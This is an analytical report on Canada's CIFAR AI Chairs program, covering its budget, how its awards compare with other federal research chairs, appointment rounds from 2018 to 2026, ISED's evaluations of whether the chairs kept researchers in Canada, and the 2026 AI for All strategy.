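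In the first phase, CIFAR dealt with ethics and social effects mainly through a separate AI & Society program. It invited proposals for workshops on policy, global dynamics, and creativity and discovery, and planned to publish the conclusions for governments and the public. It also ran policy labs for people early in their careers in government, think tanks and advocacy groups. Brent Barron, CIFAR's director of public policy, told Voinigescu that the program could take up questions that were "important, but may not necessarily be getting attention right now." By March 2021, the program had held 22 events.

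The AI & Society program had far less money than the chairs. It shared CIFAR's 7% with administration and coordination, and even that full 7% was only about a tenth of the chairs' budget. A machine-learning researcher could get five years of support, while a lawyer or economist interested in AI could usually get a workshop at most. However, CIFAR gave a chair to Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, in December 2019.

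### How the chairs compare with other federal research chairs

Canada already had two large federal chair programs. The Canada Research Chairs cover all fields and come in two tiers, the first for established researchers and the second for people earlier in their careers. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs, which began in 2008, are much larger awards for world-renowned researchers and their teams. They are worth up to $10 million over seven years, according to Queen's University's *Meet Our Research Chairs*. The 2017 budget had also added the one-time Canada 150 Research Chairs.

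The table compares the average award in the first group of AI chairs with awards in the other programs. The Canada Research Chair amounts are current and come from the Canada Research Chairs Program's *Nominate a Chair*. The Canada 150 figures are averages, assuming the $117.6 million paid for 25 chairs.

| Chair | Total | Per year | Term | Who nominates | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair | $1.03 million | $207,000 | 5 years | One of three institutes | Yes |
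| Canada Research Chair, Tier 1 | $1.4 million | $200,000 | 7 years | University | Once |
| Canada Research Chair, Tier 2 | $500,000 | $100,000 | 5 years | University | Once |
| Canada 150 Research Chair | $4.7 million | $670,000 | 7 years | University | No |
| Canada Excellence Research Chair | Up to $10 million | Up to $1.43 million | 7 years | University | No |

An AI chair was worth about as much per year as a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair. But CIFAR gave many of its chairs to assistant professors, who would normally qualify only for Tier 2, so they could get about twice as much from CIFAR as from a Canada Research Chair. Some people held both kinds of chair, including Grosse and Bengio, who each had a Canada Research Chair when CIFAR appointed them.

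CIFAR could pay for nearly ten AI chairs with what one Canada Excellence Research Chair cost. The larger award suits a university that wants to build a research program around one famous person. Canada already had Bengio, Hinton and Sutton, and the government was more worried about losing the many less famous researchers around them, so a larger number of smaller awards made sense.

The programs also distribute chairs differently. The number of Canada Research Chairs a university receives depends on how much granting-council money its researchers win, and the university can use them in any field. Universities set up Canada Excellence Research Chairs in government priority areas, according to the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program's *2022 Canada Excellence Research Chairs Competition*. CIFAR's program covered only AI, and three institutes controlled who could enter.

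The most important difference between the CIFAR chairs and the granting councils' chairs is probably the rule on outside employment. The Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, which administers the councils' chairs, requires holders to work full time at their university, but CIFAR had no such requirement. Marc Bellemare and Hugo Larochelle, both in the first group of CIFAR chairs, were research scientists at Google Brain and only adjunct professors in Montreal. Under the councils' rule, neither could have held a chair without changing jobs.

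Joint appointments with companies give the government a better reason for using CIFAR than any it stated in 2017. If they were the realistic way to keep AI researchers at universities, the usual federal chairs were a poor fit. The government could have asked the councils to write new rules for AI, but that might have been slow, and professors in other fields would have asked for the same treatment.

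### From the budget to the first 29 chairs

On 30 March 2017, the Department of Finance Canada called the awards "Canada CIFAR Chairs in AI Science," their earliest known name. CIFAR soon dropped "Science," and its February 2018 announcement used both "Canada CIFAR Chairs in Artificial Intelligence" and the present name.

More than 20 months passed between the budget and the first appointments. CIFAR (2017) announced in November 2017 that Strome would take charge of the strategy on 2 January 2018. The advisory committee followed in February, and the institutes then had to find candidates. Two of the three institutes were also very new, which probably added to the delay. The slow start helps explain why so little of the $125 million reached CIFAR in the first two years.

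CIFAR presented the first 29 chairs in Montreal on 3 December 2018, at AICan, the strategy's first annual meeting. Davidson (2018) reports in *CIFAR names 29 researchers as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at AICan meeting* that David Lametti, parliamentary secretary to the innovation minister, opened the meeting with Bernstein and Strome. All 29 chairs took part in panel discussions that day.

BrainStation's *CIFAR Names First 29 Chairs to Artificial Intelligence Cohort* (2018) reported 14 recruited and 15 retained chairs at nine universities. Mila had 14, Vector had 11 and Amii had four. Nine of the 29 were women, a share that Strome told Mann was far above the usual one among computer science professors. The group ranged from Bengio, by then one of the best-known scientists in the field, to assistant professors in their first jobs.

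The long gap also explains why sources disagree about when the program began. Davidson's 2026 article dates it to 2017, and CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (2025) calls 2025 the program's eighth year, which implies a start around 2017. But in December 2019, Davidson wrote that the program had "launched in December 2018." The government funded and named the chairs in 2017, and CIFAR made the first appointments in 2018. For measuring the program's effects, 2018 is the better starting date, because nobody held a chair before then.

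### How 50 chairs became 80

CIFAR passed its planned number of chairs within a year. It added 17 in April 2019 (Davidson, 2019, *CIFAR expands Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program to 46*) and another 34 in December.

| Announcement | New chairs | Total | Recruited | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 29 | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| April 2019 | 17 | 46 | 24 | 22 |
| December 2019 | 34 | 80 | 45 | 35 |

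The December 2019 totals are the sum of CIFAR's announcements. ISED counts 44 recruited and 36 retained among the same 80 chairs, perhaps because someone changed category. CIFAR reported nine women among the chairs in both April and December 2019, so either all 17 new chairs were men or CIFAR repeated an old figure.

The December 2019 group was less concentrated in the three hub cities. Mila's new chairs included professors at Université Laval, in Quebec City, and at the Université de Sherbrooke. Vector's included two at the University of Waterloo. But all 34 new chairs worked in Alberta, Ontario or Quebec.

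CIFAR did not explain how a budget for 50 chairs could pay for 80. The $86.5 million budget allowed $1.73 million for each of 50 chairs, but the first 29 cost only $1.03 million each, which left $56.5 million. That came to about $1.1 million for each of the 51 additional chairs CIFAR appointed by the end of 2019.

From the first round onward, the awards were smaller than the original plan implied, so CIFAR did not have to cut them to fit in more people. CIFAR may have planned larger awards in 2017 and then decided that about $1 million was enough. Or the $86.5 million may never have been only for the awards, since CIFAR described the chairs program in 2018 as including training for other students at the institutes.

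ISED's targets fit the idea that CIFAR settled on $1 million per chair and appointed as many people as it could afford. The targets were 80 chairs for 2019–20 and 85 for the next year, and $86.5 million divided among 85 chairs is $1.02 million each.

Facebook's money could have paid for only a small part of the growth. Two of the chairs named in December 2019, Siva Reddy and Pierre-Luc Bacon, were "Facebook CIFAR AI Chairs" under a US$2.625 million partnership that the company and CIFAR announced in 2017. Even if all of that money had gone to chairs, it would have funded only three or four. CIFAR said Reddy and Bacon would have complete research independence.

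With fewer chairs, CIFAR could have given each researcher an extra $700,000. That would have allowed a higher supplement or several more students, and might have kept a few researchers who had very good offers elsewhere. But no plausible supplement could have matched the largest company salaries, so CIFAR probably got more from the money by spreading it across 80 people.

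## Whether the chairs kept researchers in Canada

A chair kept a researcher in Canada only if that person would otherwise have left. CIFAR's published criteria for retained chairs did not require evidence of this, so a professor who never considered moving counts as retained just as much as one who turned down a job at Stanford.

The cost of keeping a researcher in Canada depends on how many would have left without a chair. The first 29 chairs cost about $1.03 million each. If every retained researcher would otherwise have left, the government spent that amount for each departure it prevented. If only one in five would have left, it spent about $5 million per departure prevented, because it funded five chairs for each one.

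Better evidence would come from the outside offers nominees had, or from what happened to researchers whose nominations failed. If most of the unsuccessful candidates stayed in Canada, the chairs were probably not what kept the successful ones. Neither of ISED's two evaluations of the strategy includes such a comparison.

### The 2022 evaluation

ISED's first evaluation covered the five years to March 2021, when the chairs had existed for little more than two years. ISED staff interviewed 31 people, surveyed researchers and examined CIFAR's program data. Fifty-two chairs answered the survey, about half of those active at the time.

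Program data show 105 active chairs on 31 March 2021, 55 of them recruited and 50 retained. The target was 85, but it was for the number of chairs awarded, so CIFAR could have exceeded it even if none of the 50 retained researchers had been planning to leave.

The survey offers more direct evidence. Of the 52 chairs, 39 (75%) had considered a similar post abroad, 22 of them only abroad and 17 both abroad and in Canada. This suggests how many might have left, but it does not show how many would have, because a researcher who considers a foreign job still has to get an offer and prefer it to staying. Some would have stayed even without a chair. ISED also did not separate recruited chairs from retained ones, and for someone who moved from an American university to Toronto, considering other American jobs was a normal part of looking for work.

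The other 13 had not considered a foreign post. A chair probably did not affect which country most of them worked in, although a few may have stopped looking because an institute had already promised them a chair.

ISED also asked whether the strategy helped keep people skilled in AI in Canada, and 38 of the 52 respondents agreed. The other 14 did not, even though they all held chairs the strategy funded.

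The people ISED interviewed were more enthusiastic, saying that the chairs were attracting researchers who would not have come to Canada without the strategy, and that some expatriates were returning. But most of them were CIFAR managers and board members, officials, and staff of the institutes and universities. ISED warned that many ran the program or benefited from it, so their answers may have been too positive. It tried to correct for this by comparing groups, which helps less when most of the groups have an interest in the result. The interviewees also gave reasons for staying in Canada that had little to do with the chairs, such as the presence of Bengio, Hinton and Sutton and the quality of life.

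Funding from other sources makes the effect harder to isolate. Of 51 respondents from the AI strategy, 43 also had funding from the granting councils. ISED also found problems in CIFAR's self-reported data, including double-counting and implausibly high values, though these mainly concerned publications by members of CIFAR's older research programs.

Members of the three institutes, including those who were not chairs, supervised 504 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2017–18 and 1,431 in 2020–21. Part of the increase may be people who were already studying in Canada, since professors who joined an institute presumably brought their existing students into the count. But ISED reported that applications far exceeded the available places, so adding supervisors probably did increase the number of students.

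ISED's evidence on migration is weaker. The LinkedIn index on which Canada rose 20 places comes from a 2020 impact assessment that CIFAR commissioned from the consultancy Accenture. The timing is a bigger problem than CIFAR's sponsorship, because the rise ended in 2019, when the first chairs had held their awards for about a year at most and can't have contributed much to it.

### The 2021 renewal and the second evaluation

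In the April 2021 budget, the government renewed the strategy with $443.8 million over ten years. Of this, $162.2 million was for attracting and keeping academic talent, an average of about $16 million a year, compared with $25 million a year in the original plan. Most of the rest went to commercialization, computing power and CIFAR's older research programs.

ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) assesses the second phase. The January 2025 date on its cover cannot be right, because the evaluation includes results for the whole fiscal year ending 31 March 2025. ISED probably finished it later in 2025 or in January 2026.

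This time ISED interviewed 38 people, 15 of them chairs or members of the committee that reviews nominations. Of the 120 chairs, 72 answered the survey. The list of interviewees has no category for researchers who had left Canada. The number of chairs had grown to 129 by 2023–24, close to the target of 135 for March 2026.

The table compares what chairs said in the two surveys about other jobs they had considered.

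| Considered a similar post | First survey (52 chairs) | Second survey (72 chairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Only abroad | 42% | 40% |
| Both in Canada and abroad | 33% | 21% |
| Only elsewhere in Canada | 10% | 10% |
| No other post | 15% | 19% |
| Not accounted for | 0% | 10% |

The share of surveyed chairs who had considered going abroad fell from 75% in the first survey to 61% in the second. Chairs may have become more settled, but the published answers to the second survey add up to only 90%, and the missing 10% could account for much of the drop.

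In the second survey, 42% of chairs also said their research would not have happened at all without CIFAR's money, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. These answers are the closest either evaluation comes to showing what would have happened without the program, but they concern the research rather than where the researchers would have lived. A professor without the money might have stayed in Toronto and worked on something cheaper. Chairs also had an obvious incentive to tell the department funding the program that the money mattered.

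The second evaluation has better figures on students because ISED counted only graduates whom chairs had supervised. There were 254 in 2022–23 and 310 the next year, the latter about twice the target of 160. ISED does not report how many stayed in Canada, which matters if training students is a main reason for keeping their professors.

ISED again cautioned that other federal AI programs made it hard to measure what this one had achieved, so it asked people involved in the field specifically about the effect of the strategy's funding. They may well know, but many of them received some of that funding, which could have biased their answers.

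### Canada's share of elite researchers

ISED's second evaluation also includes a count by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, in which Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers in 2019, second only to the United States. By 2022, Canada had 3% and ranked sixth. Meanwhile, the number of CIFAR chairs rose from 80 in 2019–20 to 121 in 2022–23.

ISED explains that Canada kept adding AI researchers but other countries added them faster. That may be true of AI researchers in general but is harder to believe of the elite group. For Canada's share to fall from 10% to 3% without Canada losing anyone from the group, the group would have had to more than triple worldwide in three years. ISED defines the group as the top 0.5% for 2019 but gives no cutoff for 2022, so a change of definition could account for that growth. If the percentages are comparable, Canada probably had fewer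 of these researchers in 2022, either because some left or because researchers elsewhere overtook them.

The decline does not prove that the chairs failed, since Canada's share might have fallen further without them. The top 0.5% is also a small group, so a few researchers moving can change Canada's share. But the decline casts doubt on ISED's conclusion that the program was succeeding in attracting and keeping top researchers. The C.D. Howe Institute ranked Canada second in top-tier researchers in a 2025 publication, but that ranking does not remove the doubt, because it may use a different definition or older data.

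CIFAR prefers to measure the chairs by their research impact. In a July 2025 letter, it and the three institutes told the federal government that the chairs ranked third in the world among AI research groups for impact per researcher, behind Google and Germany's Max Planck institutes and ahead of Stanford and MIT. The Canadian Press obtained the letter through an access-to-information request and reported on it in *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (paNOW, 2026).

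The comparison favours CIFAR. The institutes pick their best people for chairs, so the chairs' average should be high, while a university's average presumably includes its ordinary researchers too. Davidson's May 2026 announcement repeats the third-place ranking but leaves out "per researcher", which makes the claim sound much larger. A high average shows that the chairs are good researchers, but it doesn't show that the program kept them in Canada.

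### Who left and who stayed

The July 2025 letter also mentions chairs who had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and MIT, though paNOW gives no names or numbers. CIFAR and the institutes were asking for money, so they had a reason to stress the losses, but they are unlikely to have invented them. Two of the three destinations are universities, whereas the worry in 2017 was mostly about American companies. Letting chairs hold a company job on the side does little to stop them from leaving for another university.

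CIFAR's totals give a rough idea of turnover. The letter's total was 126 chairs. In May 2026, CIFAR announced 42 awards, of which 22 were new and 20 were renewals, according to Davidson's list. With no departures, the new awards would have brought the total to 148, but CIFAR announced 143, so at least five people seem to have stopped being chairs in those ten months. (BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent* reports 20 new awards and 22 renewals, which would mean at least three.) The former chairs may have moved abroad, retired or not had their awards renewed. Davidson lists all the new and renewed chairs but doesn't identify those who left the program.

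Three of the renewals are more telling. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski had their chairs renewed and are still professors at the University of Alberta, although DeepMind's Edmonton laboratory, which they had led, has closed. This is a fair argument for paying professors rather than relying on company laboratories. The closure also shows that a famous professor cannot guarantee that a company will stay. However, all three professors had made their careers in Edmonton before the chairs existed, so they might have stayed anyway.

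Hugo Larochelle moved from industry to academia, as the government wanted. He was at Google when he got his chair, but by 2026 he was a professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila's scientific director, and his chair was renewed. It is unclear whether the chair had much to do with his move, because he already lived in Montreal and the Mila job would have attracted many people.

Jeff Clune is harder to classify. He is a professor at the University of British Columbia and a member of the Vector Institute, and CIFAR renewed his chair in May 2026. He had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to build AI that improves itself, which investors valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round. By CIFAR's measure, Clune has stayed in Canada, and his students presumably benefit. But an award of this size can hardly determine where the co-founder of such a company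 works, and the company will probably take much of his time.

The program was also still bringing researchers to Canada. The University of Alberta's new chairs included Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant, both from New York University, and Russell Dinnage, a biologist from Florida International University. Strome told Hemmadi that some leading researchers chose Canada over Silicon Valley pay because of the country's quality of life and its network of researchers. The chairs helped build that network, so they may attract people who care little about the award itself.

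### The 2025 request and AI for All

CIFAR and the institutes wrote their letter because the program was about to run out of money for new awards. They asked for another $186 million over ten years, part of a $434 million package that would also support start-ups and commercialization. They warned that Canada would have no way to recruit more chairs after 31 March 2026. They added that researchers start looking for academic jobs nine to 12 months ahead, so a late decision could lose people even if the money eventually came.

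The government left the request out of its autumn 2025 budget. In January 2026, a spokesman for AI minister Evan Solomon said that decisions on the chairs would be part of a new national strategy.

On 21 May 2026, CIFAR committed the last $24 million of the $162.2 million from the 2021 renewal. Three-quarters of the 42 awards went to researchers at Amii. The money was fully committed five years early because CIFAR sets aside five years of funding for each award, so the last awards end in 2031. Strome said every existing chair had funding until at least March 2027 and that there was "no gap". The warning about March 2026 was therefore somewhat exaggerated, although CIFAR may have approved the May awards before that date.

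The average award had fallen from $207,000 a year for the first 29 chairs to about $114,000 a year, based on $24 million divided among 42 people over five years. CIFAR did not say how it divided the money, and some of the 42 may have received much more than others. CIFAR was then describing the competition for researchers as an "unprecedented global war", but if the average is representative, it was offering a little over half as much per year as in 2018.

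Two weeks later, on 4 June, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All, the new national strategy. His release promises investment in the chairs but gives no number or sum. The government plans to increase the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) gives the same goal. McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026) reports roughly 70 more appointments, which would bring the total to about 213. Both figures could be right if the government expects a dozen or more of the current chairs to leave or not be renewed.

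The first awards under AI for All came that autumn. CIFAR created six new chairs, one of which went to Eva Portelance, who studies language learning in people and machines, according to HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026). In November, McGill announced that two of six new chairs, probably the same six, had gone to David Meger, who works on robots that learn, and AJung Moon, who works on the safety of AI and robots. Both were already associate professors at McGill, and the university did not mention whether either had an offer from abroad.

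Future evaluators will also have to account for a larger federal program, the Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs, which are meant to bring leading scholars to Canada. The government has named the first 64 chairs and is funding them with $504 million over eight years, according to University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy*. Most are worth either $500,000 or $1 million a year, several times the average CIFAR award of May 2026.
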